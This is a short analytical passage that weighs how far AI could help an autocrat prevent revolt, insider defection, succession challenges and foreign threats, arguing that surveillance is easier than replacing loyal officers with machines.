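The case that AI could prevent revolt is stronger than the case that it could prevent defection by insiders. A ruler does not need perfect AI to catch organisers, and evidence from China suggests that imperfect systems already help. To replace insiders, however, he would need machines that could use force, maintain themselves and stay loyal in untested conditions. Revolt could therefore become almost impossible while a ruler still needed the army, leaving officers and officials as the main check on him at home.

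Whether AI closes the succession route is the least certain, because that depends on whom the AI is built to obey after the ruler dies. The foreign routes depend least on loyalty, so even perfectly obedient AI would not make a ruler safe from another country with equally good AI and a larger economy.
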